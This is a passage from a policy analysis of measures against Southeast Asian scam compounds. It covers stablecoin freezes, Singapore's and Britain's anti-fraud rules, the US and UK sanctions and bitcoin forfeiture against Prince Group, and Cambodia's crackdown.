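Revoking Huione Pay's licence in 2025 therefore did little harm to Cambodia's rulers, because the business continued under another name with a new licence. The central bank may have missed the connection, but H-Pay's first address was in the same building as a bank that had reportedly been linked to Huione, and the new signs were on public streets. If officials did know, the revocation was like Cambodia's raids of 2022, enforcement that did the rulers little harm.

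In June 2026 FinCEN proposed adding H-Pay to the ban, along with any successor that takes over Huione's assets or continues its business under a new name. This was essentially what the commenter had asked for a year earlier. The wider definition may help banks that already suspect a company, but they still have to work out which new payment firm in Phnom Penh is Huione's successor, and FinCEN says only that it may publish future name changes. H-Pay had its licence for about ten months and had reportedly lost it by the time the proposal came out. An official list, updated within days of a change, would be more useful than the wider definition.

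The Justice Department acted more directly that month, seizing a cloud computing account that hosted the internal systems of several Huione subsidiaries, according to the IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group* (2026). Huione can replace the account, but the records in it might identify customers and wallets that the blockchain does not.

### Freezing stablecoins

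Huione's weakest point was its dependence on Tether, the company that issues USDT, the dollar-pegged token used for payment in Huione's marketplace. USDT is a program that runs on a blockchain, and Tether can block any address in it. The owner of a blocked wallet can still see the tokens but can't send them. Baker McKenzie's *The $225 Million Crypto Seizure* (2025) describes a case in which Tether went further, destroying the frozen tokens and issuing the same amount to a wallet controlled by the US Secret Service.

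A stablecoin issuer can freeze funds without the host jurisdiction's help, even in an unhosted wallet, one that no exchange or bank holds for its owner. Transparency International U.S. notes that a 2026 FATF report on stablecoins highlights the misuse of such wallets. When no exchange is involved, the issuer may be the only company that can stop the payment.

The amounts frozen are small compared with the flows. In July 2024 a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a Huione wallet. In September 2026 American authorities, with Tether's help, seized $52.8 million in 52 wallets connected to Xinbi, about a day and a half of Xinbi's turnover. The US Scam Center Strike Force has restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency in its wider work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*. That is about 1%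 of the $64 billion the UN estimates the scam industry earns worldwide each year.

Comparing the $52.8 million freeze with Xinbi's turnover understates its effect, because a freeze catches only the money in a wallet at that moment. The frozen money may have been a large share of what Xinbi and its merchants held that day. Two of the wallets, which held $12 million in total, collected payments from vendors. Xinbi's administrators complained to users about Tether's "arbitrary freezing" and admitted that unlocking the money was much harder than they had expected. Telling customers that their money is stuck may hurt a business that sells guarantees more than the loss itself.

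Criminal businesses have responded by looking for tokens that nobody can freeze. Two months after the July 2024 freeze, Huione launched USDH, a stablecoin advertised as "unfreezable". FATF reported in July 2026 that criminal networks were issuing tokens built to resist freezing. After the September seizure, Xinbi announced that it would switch to USDD, a stablecoin harder to seize than Tether's.

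But a token is useful to a launderer only if other people will accept it. Robinson says that payments on the guarantee marketplaces, including Huione's, were all in USDT, which suggests that USDH never replaced it even among Huione's own merchants. They apparently preferred a token that Tether might freeze to one that few outsiders would accept. That choice is reasonable while issuers freeze only about 1% of the money. More frequent freezes would make USDT less attractive, and Xinbi's move to USDD will show whether merchants will follow.

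### The spam banks as a precedent

The classic evidence for attacking payments comes from *Click Trajectories* (2011), a study of three months of spam advertising medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought more than 100 products and traced each card payment to the bank that processed it for the seller. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer could replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank meant fees, paperwork and a delay of days or weeks.

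*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) studied what happened when trademark owners used this weakness. The owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which pressed the banks to close the sellers' accounts. Some groups selling pirated software shut down. Sellers of medicines held out better, but they had to keep finding new banks, and they lost genuine sales when they began screening buyers to keep out investigators. One seller complained on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Visa and Mastercard could enforce their own contracts, so none of this required the governments of the countries where the banks operated to prosecute anyone.

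Cryptocurrency laundering is only partly concentrated. Tudou and Xinbi were handling nearly $2 billion a month, or about $24 billion a year, which is 15% of the $158 billion that TRM Labs estimates for all illicit cryptocurrency flows in 2025. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different firms. The marketplaces' share of scam money is probably higher, since the total includes sanctions evasion, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 95%. Thousands of separate launderers work through the marketplaces, and they can keep serving their regular customers when a marketplace closes.

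Marketplaces are also quicker to replace than the spammers' banks were, because a new one doesn't need permission from a card network. It only needs a reputation good enough for strangers to trust it with deposits. Huione avoided having to build that reputation again by buying into Tudou while its own marketplace was still open, and Xinbi was already well known when Huione closed.

Tether and Telegram are more like the three banks. Xinbi can replace Telegram more easily than Tether because it has its own messaging app, although an app that users must install separately is a worse place to find new customers. Xinbi's payment app took in $94.6 million in December 2025, according to TRM Labs, but the app handles USDT, so Tether can freeze that money too.

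Robinson wants governments to require messaging platforms to close these marketplaces and stablecoin issuers to find and freeze the wallets behind them. Elliptic sells the tracing that issuers would need, so he has a financial interest in such a rule, but the events of 2025 and 2026 support his case. Telegram banned Xinbi, tolerated it for more than a year, then banned it again after an American court authorised a seizure. A legal duty would make such a reversal less likely. It could also require Tether to freeze a listed wallet within hours, before the holder can move the money, with a quick appeal for people who unknowingly received tainted tokens.

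Card networks had an advantage that a stablecoin issuer lacks, because buyers of spam-advertised medicines wanted to pay by card and sellers who lost their banks lost those customers. A romance-baiting victim sends whatever token the fraudster asks for, including one that can't be frozen. The victim's bank or cryptocurrency exchange could still hold the payment before it leaves. When launderers want ordinary money, they need an exchange or dealer that will accept that token. If they must swap it for USDT first, Tether gets another chance to freeze the money.

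## Stopping payments in the victims' countries

A victim's bank has to obey the law of the victim's country. Police there can have the bank freeze a payment, and lawmakers can make it refund one, without help from the Cambodian government or a militia on the Myanmar border. Singapore and Britain have both used such measures for long enough to see what happened to losses.

### How the money gets away

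Suppose a woman in Leeds chats for six weeks with a man invented by a fraudster, then decides to put £20,000 into the investment site he recommends. The site gives her the details of an account at another British bank, held by a money mule, a person who lets criminals use their account, often for a fee. Her bank checks whether the name she typed matches the account (confirmation of payee) and may show her a warning. She approves the payment anyway, because the fraudster has told her to ignore warnings. Banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Passwords and fingerprint checks don't stop it, because the real customer is paying.

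The money reaches the mule's account in seconds, and the mule's handlers split it among other accounts, then withdraw it as cash or buy cryptocurrency. A bank can freeze only what is still in the account when the request arrives, and each transfer adds another bank that investigators have to reach. FATF's November 2026 report on scam compounds therefore calls the first 24 to 72 hours critical for freezing funds, according to *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds* (Muncaster, 2026).

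Romance-baiting victims usually miss that window for their early payments because they still believe their profits are real. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a consultancy's study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, cites evidence that victims take up to 18 months on average to report an investment scam. The evidence comes from 594 clients of Refundee, a firm that helps people claim refunds, and these clients may take longer to report than most victims.

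### Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre

An anti-scam centre shortens the delay by seating bank staff beside police officers. When a victim reports a payment, an officer can pass the account number to an employee of the bank that holds the account, who freezes it and sees where the money went next. An employee of the next bank can then do the same. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) recommends this model, which Hong Kong uses.

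The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) says the centre "recovered" more than S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, about 24% of the S$410.6 million that victims lost. The word is misleading because the police use it for money they have frozen, whether or not the victim gets it back. The centre froze about 26% of the losses in ordinary currency but only 12% of those in cryptocurrency. The police say it also saved at least another S$127.1 million by contacting people in the middle of a scam, though nobody can know how much those people would otherwise have sent.

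Banks can also use police leads to find scam accounts that no victim has reported. In one trial, the police gave selected banks a list of accounts linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found and disrupted at least one more.

Singapore's annual scam losses fell from a record S$1.11 billion in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025, according to Malay Mail (2026). The police then reported a 17.9% fall in the first half of 2026 compared with the same period in 2025. The real fall is probably smaller, because the police have raised their first estimate in each of the past two years. The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025) gives the original figures for 2024 and 2025.

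| First half of | Losses as first published | Losses after revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | S$385.6 million | S$522.4 million |
| 2025 | S$456.4 million | S$500.2 million |
| 2026 | S$410.6 million | Not yet revised |

In August 2025, losses appeared to have fallen by almost 13% in a year, but revised figures put the fall at 4.3%. The latest fall will be about 10% if the 2026 figure is revised up by as much as the 2025 figure was, but losses will have risen if it is revised up by as much as the 2024 figure was. The number of cases is more reliable because the count for early 2025 hardly changed on revision. Cases fell by 14.4% in the following year.

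The centre alone cannot explain the improvement, because it opened in 2019 and losses still reached a record five years later. In December 2024 Singapore added its Shared Responsibility Framework, which covers phishing. A bank that neglected its anti-phishing duties must pay the victim's loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss.

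The framework doesn't cover payments that victims make themselves, which were involved in 80.8% of cases in early 2026. Phishing losses fell by two-thirds in a year, to S$9.6 million, but this was less than a quarter of the total fall in losses. Investment, job and love scams are closer to what the compounds do. Combined losses from these scams fell by about 16%, from S$255.1 million to S$213.1 million, although the framework doesn't refund their victims.

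Singapore made many other changes in the same period. It introduced caning for scam offences at the end of 2025 and a limit of ten postpaid SIM cards per person in February 2026. The police disrupted 47,500 phone lines in six months and stopped some people from opening cryptocurrency accounts. Cambodia and Myanmar were also raiding compounds, which may have interrupted some scams aimed at Singapore. Because so much changed at once, the figures can't show which measures worked.

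### Britain's reimbursement rule

Britain made refunds compulsory in October 2024. The victim's bank or payment firm must normally repay the money within five business days, up to £85,000, and the firm that received the payment covers half. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and may refuse a customer who was careless unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between a customer's own accounts.

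The rule changed the most for firms where money mules hold accounts, which had generally paid nothing when stolen money arrived. It also gave firms outside an earlier voluntary refund code a new reason to stop their own customers from sending money to fraudsters. One of these firms told Frontier that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in new detection software and payment holds, and that its losses had been about half what it had forecast.

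Frontier found that APP fraud over Faster Payments, Britain's instant-transfer network, was about 21% lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. The rule would be expected to produce this pattern if it worked, but firms with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway. The rule took effect for every firm on the same day, so Frontier had no unaffected group to compare them with.

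The banks' own figures rose instead. PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* (2026) gives the rise for 2025, using data from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The newest figures, in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), show APP losses rising another 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million from the £257.5 million UK Finance had reported for the first half of 2025.

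Both sets of figures could be right. UK Finance dates a scam to when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier dates it to when it happened, and counts it only if the victim reported it within six months. A claim closed in spring 2026 after an 18-month delay is for a scam from autumn 2024, when the rule was just starting. The delay can therefore still account for much of the rise in investment fraud, but if UK Finance's investment losses keep climbing through 2027, Frontier's explanation will look wrong.

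The six-month limit also excludes many of the compounds' long investment and romance scams. Losses from these two types of scam reached record highs in 2025, while losses from impersonation and fake invoices fell to record lows, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Many romance-baiting victims first send money to their own account at a genuine cryptocurrency exchange, so the refund rule does not apply. So the good evidence for the rule comes mostly from frauds that matter less to the compounds.

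UK Finance complains that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud". Its members have an interest in saying so because they pay the refunds, but a refund alone takes nothing from the fraudsters. Victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. The reimbursement rule reduces a compound's income when it leads a bank to block the payment or close the mule's account.

### Carelessness, delays and displacement

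Economists would expect some moral hazard, because people may take less care if they know that the bank will refund them. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer was careless, but they told Frontier that the standard was hard to use, so they may have refunded many careless customers. A better reason to doubt the problem is that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so few can have become reckless because of it, though this could change as awareness spreads. Customers might also invent scams to claim the money. Banks confirmed this in 0.5% of claims by value, and a few suspect that it happens more often.

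Banks that fear paying refunds may also hold up legitimate payments. Frontier found extra checks mainly on payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, suspected mule accounts and customers who might be vulnerable. Use of Faster Payments kept growing, but this is weak evidence that legitimate payments weren't held up, because delaying a few thousand house deposits would barely change the total volume.

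The most serious objection is that fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. UK losses from APP fraud through payments abroad, which are outside the rule, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The consumer group Which? (2026) also points to a sharp rise in transfers within the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover either. Frontier estimates that APP fraud through cryptocurrency exchanges grew from £59 million to £153 million, but it had been growing since spring 2023, well before the rule. Most of this fraud is also already included in the data that show the 21% fall.

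Frontier estimates the rule's benefit at £73 million a year and the extra cost to firms at £44 million to £56 million, for a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding an estimated £18 million for scams that victims have yet to report, and subtracting the whole £39 million rise in fraud abroad, gives a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier thinks the true result is better, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible given how much AI tools have improved, but nobody has measured it.

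Stricter banks don't always push fraud into cryptocurrency. Singapore's fraud losses in cryptocurrency fell by 43% in a year, to S$65.5 million, although the police figure excludes victims who paid a fake cryptocurrency platform from a bank account.

A shift to less protected countries is harder to detect. Irish losses rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). UK Finance's figures also rose that year, so the Irish increase is weak evidence that Britain's rule pushed English-speaking fraudsters to Ireland. The compounds' recruitment of German, Polish and Dutch speakers is better evidence that they look for new markets, though it doesn't show that British or Singaporean rules are the reason.

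### Duties on platforms and phone companies

Banks see a scam only after weeks of messages between the scammer and the victim. UK Finance traces 58% of APP cases in the first half of 2026 to online platforms and 16% to phone networks. Each group accounted for a third of the money lost. UK Finance wants both industries to help pay for prevention. In one trial, a large platform that received banks' intelligence detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

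Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, provides for duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on payment rules that would make a platform liable to a bank that has refunded a victim if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. The rules also call for phone companies to cooperate with banks against fraud.

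The United States mostly relies on voluntary help from technology companies. Federal law requires banks to refund transfers that thieves make without permission, but generally not payments that customers approve themselves.

Singapore has the best early data on platform duties. It issued codes of practice to large platforms in June 2024 and stricter ones in August 2026, with proposed fines of up to S$10 million. Its police credit such safeguards for a 14.1% fall in scam cases on the regulated services in the first half of 2026. But all scam cases fell by 14.4%, so the decline was no greater on the regulated services than overall. Cases on Carousell, a regulated marketplace, rose by 17.1%.

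### What a country can do alone

Britain finalised its reimbursement rule in December 2023 and began enforcing it ten months later, without agreement from any other government. By contrast, a raid in Poipet requires Cambodian police, and the Cambodian government can undo its own measures, as it did by licensing H-Pay. Domestic rules have opponents, including banks that don't want to pay for fraud that begins on Facebook, but a parliament can overrule them.

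Stopping payments in one country protects mainly that country's residents. British APP losses and all Singaporean scam losses came to about $1.5 billion in 2025, a little over 2% of the industry's estimated $64 billion a year. Ending all of those frauds would barely reduce the rents that the compounds' protectors collect. Americans lost more than $10 billion to Southeast Asian operations in 2024, so an equally effective American rule would hurt the compounds much more.

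Countries can also freeze money for one another. The United States joined FRONTIER+, a network of police forces and anti-scam units, in the first half of 2026, bringing it to 14 jurisdictions. In a joint operation that year, ten members seized about S$207 million from more than 101,000 bank accounts, an average of roughly S$2,000 each. Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia took part, but Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar did not, so investigators have to stop the money before it reaches a bank in those three countries.

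## Sanctions and asset seizure against Prince Group

Blocking payments leaves the owners of the compounds with their past earnings. In October 2025 the United States and Britain targeted that wealth by sanctioning Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Group and an adviser to Cambodia's leaders, along with his associates and companies. Three months later Cambodia sent him to China. Few people with his connections in Phnom Penh have lost so much to outside pressure, but several governments were pressing Cambodia at the time, so it is hard to tell whose pressure worked.

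### The indictment and the bitcoin

Prince Group's public business was property, finance and entertainment. According to U.S. Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks*, it also ran at least ten scam compounds in Cambodia, where trafficked workers cheated people abroad. Some of the compounds belonged to Jin Bei, a hotel and casino company. When the FBI broke up a money-laundering network in New York in 2022, it identified 259 Americans who had lost $18 million to scammers at Jin Bei, an average of about $70,000 each.

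The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds* sets out the criminal case. Prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Chen with conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering, for which he could face 40 years in prison. They allege that he kept ledgers showing which fraud ran in which room, that he discussed beating workers who "caused trouble", and that he and his executives bribed officials to keep the police away. He was still at large when the indictment became public on 14 October 2025. Prince Group denied the accusations.

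On the same day, the department filed a civil forfeiture complaint for 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. Such a suit is against the property, so the government can win it without convicting the owner. The sum is more than the lower estimate of what all of Cambodia's compounds earn in a year ($12.5 billion) and about 21 times the $700 million in cryptocurrency that the US Scam Center Strike Force has restrained.

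Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it, as Tether can freeze its own tokens. Whoever has the private keys, the secret codes that control a wallet, controls the money. Chen kept these keys himself, yet the United States already had the coins in its custody when it sued. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how it got them, so outsiders cannot judge whether it could do the same to another scam boss. The complaint only asked a court to award the $15 billion to the government, though some news outlets reported that Washington had "confiscated" it.

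### What a designation does

Alongside the indictment, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added 146 people and companies to its sanctions lists. Britain sanctioned Chen, his holding company and his main associates the same day.

A designation freezes any property that the listed person has in the United States or that is held by an American. Whoever holds the property must report it to OFAC. Americans everywhere must stop dealing with the listed person, and so must anyone whose transaction passes through the United States. A dollar transfer from Hong Kong to London, for example, usually passes through a bank in New York. The rule against Huione closes a route into American banks but does not freeze any property.

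Foreigners outside the United States have more freedom, but they may not cause an American to break the rules, and the Treasury may sanction them if they do certain kinds of business with a listed person. It can also fine a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. A Singapore bank with a large dollar business therefore has good reason to drop a listed customer even if Singapore has not listed him, while a Sihanoukville landlord who takes cash faces much less risk.

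Americans must also treat an unlisted company as blocked if listed people together own at least half of it, directly or through other companies. For example, if two listed men own 30% and 25% of a Hong Kong wine importer, the company is blocked because their combined share is 55%. If the second man gives his shares to his unlisted wife, the listed share falls to 30%, and the company is free to trade unless someone can show that he still secretly owns the shares.

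In March 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14390, which directs the government to use every available tool against foreign networks that defraud Americans. The Treasury cited the order when it announced the later rounds of sanctions, but it listed the Prince Group targets in June and on 5 November 2026 under the same older order on transnational criminal organisations that it had used in October 2025. The new order seems to have made these cases a higher priority without expanding what OFAC can freeze.

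### Four rounds of listings

| Date | Listings tied to Prince Group | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | 146 | Chen Zhi, his executives, Prince Bank, and 117 other businesses, mostly offshore shell companies |
| 23 June 2026 | 35 | Chen's reputed deputy, investors in a compound, and front companies in Hong Kong and Britain |
| 5 November 2026 | 45 | An executive's wife, a personal assistant, two other associates and 41 companies or other entities |
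| 19 November 2026 | 3 | A man who rented a compound from the group, and two companies he chairs |

Later rounds of sanctions added people the first one missed. Chen Bo was a director of at least six of the companies that OFAC listed in October 2025, but OFAC did not list him until June 2026. *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates* (Greig, 2026) reports that in those eight months he transferred several properties and businesses in Japan and Cambodia to his wife, He Yujing, and an associate, Visal Pang. Mr. Sanctions' *November 5, 2026* (2026), which collects the official details, adds that He Yujing received a mansion in Tokyo. OFAC listed He Yujing and Pang in November, more than a year after the first round. Britain had already sanctioned Pang in March.

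OCCRP's *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia's Prince Group* reports that another executive, Hu Xiaowei, used four identities and that the October list included only one of them, "Chen Xiaoer". Under that name he was a director of a company in Palau that had leased an island for 99 years to build a resort. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* identifies Hu as the group's "second-in-command". A bank that searched the American list for "Hu Xiaowei" between October and June would have found nothing.

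The extra layers of companies make Hu's connection to scam money harder to see. Several million dollars from scam victims reached Future Wing, a Hong Kong asset manager owned by Future King, a British Virgin Islands company that Hu controls. The directors and officers who sign for such companies are his subordinates. One of them, Kong Ka On, also controlled 11 British companies, including Terra Cotta Warriors Isle of Dogs Ltd. A Hong Kong bank clerk who looks up Future Wing's officers finds the names of two other subordinates, Ho Ho Ming and Li Hui, but no obvious connection to a compound in Cambodia.

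Qiu Yong, whom OFAC listed in November, used a similar arrangement. He owned companies in the British Virgin Islands that controlled Hong Kong businesses in money lending and the wine trade, and his personal assistant served as secretary and co-director of several of them. He has passports from Cambodia, Turkey and Saint Lucia. According to Greig, the Treasury says senior executives relied on offshore holding companies, nominee directors and corporate service firms. It argues that these gave the group access to the international financial system and made its business look legitimate.

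People can set up a company in days and transfer a house to a spouse in an afternoon, but OFAC took eight to thirteen months to catch up with such changes. Expensive real estate is easier to pursue, because the mansion in Tokyo stays there whoever holds the deed. However, a US designation does not bind a Japanese land registry or a Singaporean court, so authorities in those countries must act as well.

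Some other governments have acted against Prince Group. Singapore seized S$39 million from the private sale of a building linked to the group to a local car company (The Star, *Singapore seizes S$39mil from sale of building linked to Cambodia’s Prince Group*, 2026). Japanese police reportedly arrested Hu a few days before the June sanctions (Rubenfeld, *Prince Group ‘second-in-command’ sanctioned by US after reported arrest in Japan*, 2026). The British Virgin Islands' financial investigators helped with the November round (Newsroom America, *Treasury Sanctions 46 Targets Tied to Prince Group Scam Network*, 2026). The Treasury says other countries have seized or frozen billions of dollars in property since October 2025, but it gives no list.

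The sanctions worked partly as a public accusation, giving police and banks in places where the group kept its wealth a reason to investigate and names to search for. Those places, unlike Cambodia, had little to gain by protecting Chen.

### Cambodia's campaign and its numbers

The Cambodian government dates its campaign against online scams from July 2025, three months before the American action. Its totals have risen quickly from an early figure of more than 250 sites. *Cambodia Freezes More Than US$300 Million in Online Scam Crackdown* (2026), from the state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse, reports that by the end of August 2026 the authorities had inspected 832 locations, raided 663 of them and taken control of 86 major compounds. They had also revoked 18 casino licences and suspended nine more.

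These totals mix very different places. According to the same announcement, scammers now work from rented rooms, guesthouses, cars and coffee shops. If raids on a flat with six workers and a walled site with 3,000 each count as one location, the total is a poor measure of how much of the industry has gone.

The number of people is more informative. Police detained nearly 30,000 suspects, about a fifth of the 150,000 workers that Sims estimated for Cambodia. By the end of September the government had sent 22,892 foreigners home. Many others left on their own, and Greig describes workers fleeing the compounds and crowding into embassies after Chen's arrest. That still leaves many people unaccounted for, unless the 150,000 estimate was far too high. Some are presumably in the rented rooms and some have gone abroad.

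At least one boss, a Malaysian named Chui Kok Wa, fled Cambodia after the disruption there and opened a new operation in Madagascar in the summer of 2026, according to American prosecutors. He allegedly stole $516,695 from 74 cryptocurrency wallets before the authorities broke up the operation. OFAC listed him on 5 November. His case is better evidence of displacement than the discovery of a new compound, because prosecutors have traced the same man from Cambodia to Madagascar.

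Amnesty International's count reflects much worse on the government. In June 2026, Amnesty identified 86 compounds in Cambodia, up from 53 in its previous count. The increase does not prove that 33 compounds opened in the meantime, because researchers may have learned of older ones. Amnesty found signs of state intervention at only 24 of the 86 compounds and none at the other 62 (72%).

The Cambodian government says every large scam site in the country is gone, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse. It also says it has taken control of 86 major compounds. Amnesty counted the same number, but the two lists may not cover the same sites. If they do, and Amnesty was right in June, the authorities took control of 62 large sites in less than three months after leaving them alone for most of a year. That is possible, since the campaign clearly intensified in 2026. Checking it would require little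 more than a published list of addresses and a visit to each.

The campaign has reached further into the state than Cambodia's raids of 2022 did. The government says it has taken legal action against 15 suspects in cases involving officials, including a deputy prosecutor, a deputy head of immigration, a deputy police commissioner of Phnom Penh and a former director-general at the foreign ministry. But the state agency's list includes no ministers or senators, so it omits Ly Yong Phat and Kok An, two senators whom the United States sanctioned in September 2024 and April 2026 respectively.

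### What happened to Prince Group in Cambodia

In January 2026, Cambodia stripped Chen of his titles and the citizenship that had protected him from extradition, and sent him to China. It extradited an associate, Liu Ren, that June (Zhang, 2026, *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia*). In July, *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026) reported a new charge against Chen that could bring the death penalty.

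Cambodian investigators then linked 198 companies to the group, 98 of them registered in Cambodia, according to The Straits Times' *Anti-scam action sees US$1b in Cambodia’s Prince Group assets frozen* (2026). Courts issued 32 arrest warrants and froze buildings, casinos and thousands of other properties worth nearly $1 billion. The government is asking Interpol to help find at least 29 suspects who have fled, and says it is working with the FBI and the Chinese police.

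The owners keep title to the frozen property until courts rule. The government is considering whether to manage it temporarily or transfer it permanently to the state. Kiripost's *Cambodia Freezes Prince Group’s $1B Asset, Continues To Pursue Suspects* reports that analysts want compensation for trafficking victims and action against powerful people with alleged links to the scam networks.

The size of the freeze also suggests that the American sanctions had left most of the group's property in Cambodia in place a year after they were imposed. Kiripost's *US Sanctions Two Cambodians, 23 Local Companies Linked to Prince Group* counts 23 Cambodian companies in the sanctions round of 5 November, two weeks after the government announced its freeze. In the host country, an American listing deters banks and foreign partners, but only the local courts can seize property such as a casino.

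### Whose pressure worked

Greig attributes the raids to pressure from the United States, China and Thailand, while Loughlin thinks China's pressure mattered more than America's. The order of events rules out a few simple explanations but doesn't establish why the raids happened.

The American action of October 2025 cannot have started a campaign that began in July. Earlier American measures might have contributed, including the sanctions on Ly Yong Phat and the finding against Huione in May 2025. But Cambodia and Thailand also fought on their border in July, and Thai officials were accusing Cambodia's elite of profiting from scams. The October action could still have led to Chen's arrest, which came less than three months later.

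In those three months, South Korea also put pressure on Phnom Penh over the death of a Korean student held by a criminal gang in Cambodia, and in November it imposed its own sanctions on Prince Group. Fighting with Thailand resumed in December. Cambodia had left FATF's grey list only in 2023 and had a reputation with foreign banks to protect. All these pressures pushed Cambodia in the same direction, and no comparable Cambodian tycoon faced some of them without the others.

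The decision to send Chen to Beijing rather than Brooklyn is weaker evidence of Chinese influence than it seems. Cambodia has an extradition treaty with China but not with the United States, so China was the easier destination regardless of who forced the decision. Cambodia's rulers also had their own reason to prefer China, because a public trial in Brooklyn would have covered the alleged bribes, and Chen could have named the people who took them in exchange for a shorter sentence.

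Comparing the people Cambodia gave up with those it kept provides better evidence. Ly Yong Phat and Kok An are under American sanctions but remain beyond the reach of foreign courts. Chen Zhi, Liu Ren and Huione's chairman, Li Xiong, all went to China. China had its own reasons to want men like these. Its police say that Liu founded a group that ran gambling websites and aggressively recruited Chinese customers. China was also interested in Prince Group before the October sanctions. The Treasury noted at the time that Chinese police already wanted Jack Zhu, one of Chen's directors, for money laundering.

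This pattern favours Loughlin's view, but the senators are members of the ruling elite, while Chen was a Chinese émigré who had bought or earned his place beside it. He would have been easier to give up whichever country asked. Three extraditions and two sanctioned senators are also too few cases to show whether a Chinese request or a foreign birthplace made the difference.

American seizures and Chinese demands may have worked only in combination. The reasoning behind p × L > R + K also applies to a single tycoon. In an invented example, Chen pays his protectors $100 million a year, and giving him up would also anger allies, which would cost them another $10 million. If they keep him, there is a 25% chance that China imposes a penalty that costs them $200 million. The expected penalty of $50 million is less than the $110 million they would lose by giving him up, so they keep him.

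Now suppose the United States takes his bitcoin and other countries freeze his property, so that he can pay only $20 million. Giving him up costs the protectors $30 million, which is less than the expected Chinese penalty, still $50 million, so they hand him over. They would have kept protecting him for $20 million if China had made no demand, or for $100 million if his assets had not been seized. If something like this happened, it makes little sense to ask which government deserves the credit.

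### Whose losses rose

Chen's own losses were enormous, but he was closer to a middleman than a ruler of Cambodia. Scam operators apparently paid him for shelter, and he paid officials, according to the indictment. Newsroom America reports that Zhao Hui, whom OFAC listed on 19 November, leased a scam compound from Prince Group and paid Chen protection fees. Zhao also ran a compound of his own that mainly targeted Americans and Europeans.

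Outsiders can't say whether the rulers' losses exceeded the rents they had been getting from Prince Group. The Treasury gives no figure for Zhao's fees, and the Justice Department's announcement gives no total for the bribes. The losses are just as hard to estimate. A senator under American sanctions loses whatever he has in dollars or in places that follow Washington's list, and perhaps the ability to send his money abroad in future. Ly Yong Phat's conglomerate and four of his hotels have been on the list for more than two years without any visible break between him and the ruling party.

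The cost of a crackdown, K, may also have been lower for Prince Group than for other protected businesses, or even negative. Its frozen property in Cambodia is worth nearly $1 billion, about 3% of the country's 2022 GDP. If the state takes ownership, whoever chooses the companies that buy or manage the buildings will have something valuable to give away. Loughlin describes a ruling party that has shared out timber, land and casinos in turn, and it could easily do the same with Prince Group's casinos. Selling the property openly and using the proceeds to compensate victims would deprive the elite of that opportunity.

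Until Cambodia decides, its behaviour could be explained in two ways. The rulers may have concluded that the whole industry now harms them more than it benefits them. If so, the raids should continue and eventually reach the senators. Or they may have concluded this only about Chen and other foreigners wanted by China, while the smaller operations in rented rooms find new protectors. The prosecution of a deputy police commissioner is some evidence for the first explanation, but at the end of 2026 the stronger evidence is for the second, because nobody has charged either senator.

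## FATF listing of Cambodia and Myanmar

Sanctions reach tycoons in a host country one at a time, whereas a FATF listing affects everyone there who uses a bank. FATF removed Cambodia from its grey list in February 2023 while the country's scam compounds were still growing, and Myanmar's compounds have grown since FATF black-listed the country in October 2022.

### How a country gets on and off the lists

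FATF's 40 members are 38 countries or territories and two regional organisations, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are not members, but they belong to the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, a regional body that applies the same standards.

A listing usually starts with a mutual evaluation, in which officials from other countries review a country's laws, visit for a few weeks and give two sets of ratings. The first covers FATF's 40 Recommendations, which set out the laws and institutions a country should have. The second covers 11 outcomes, such as whether police investigate money laundering and courts confiscate the proceeds. Evaluators don't count scam compounds, but a country with a large fraud industry should score badly on the outcomes.

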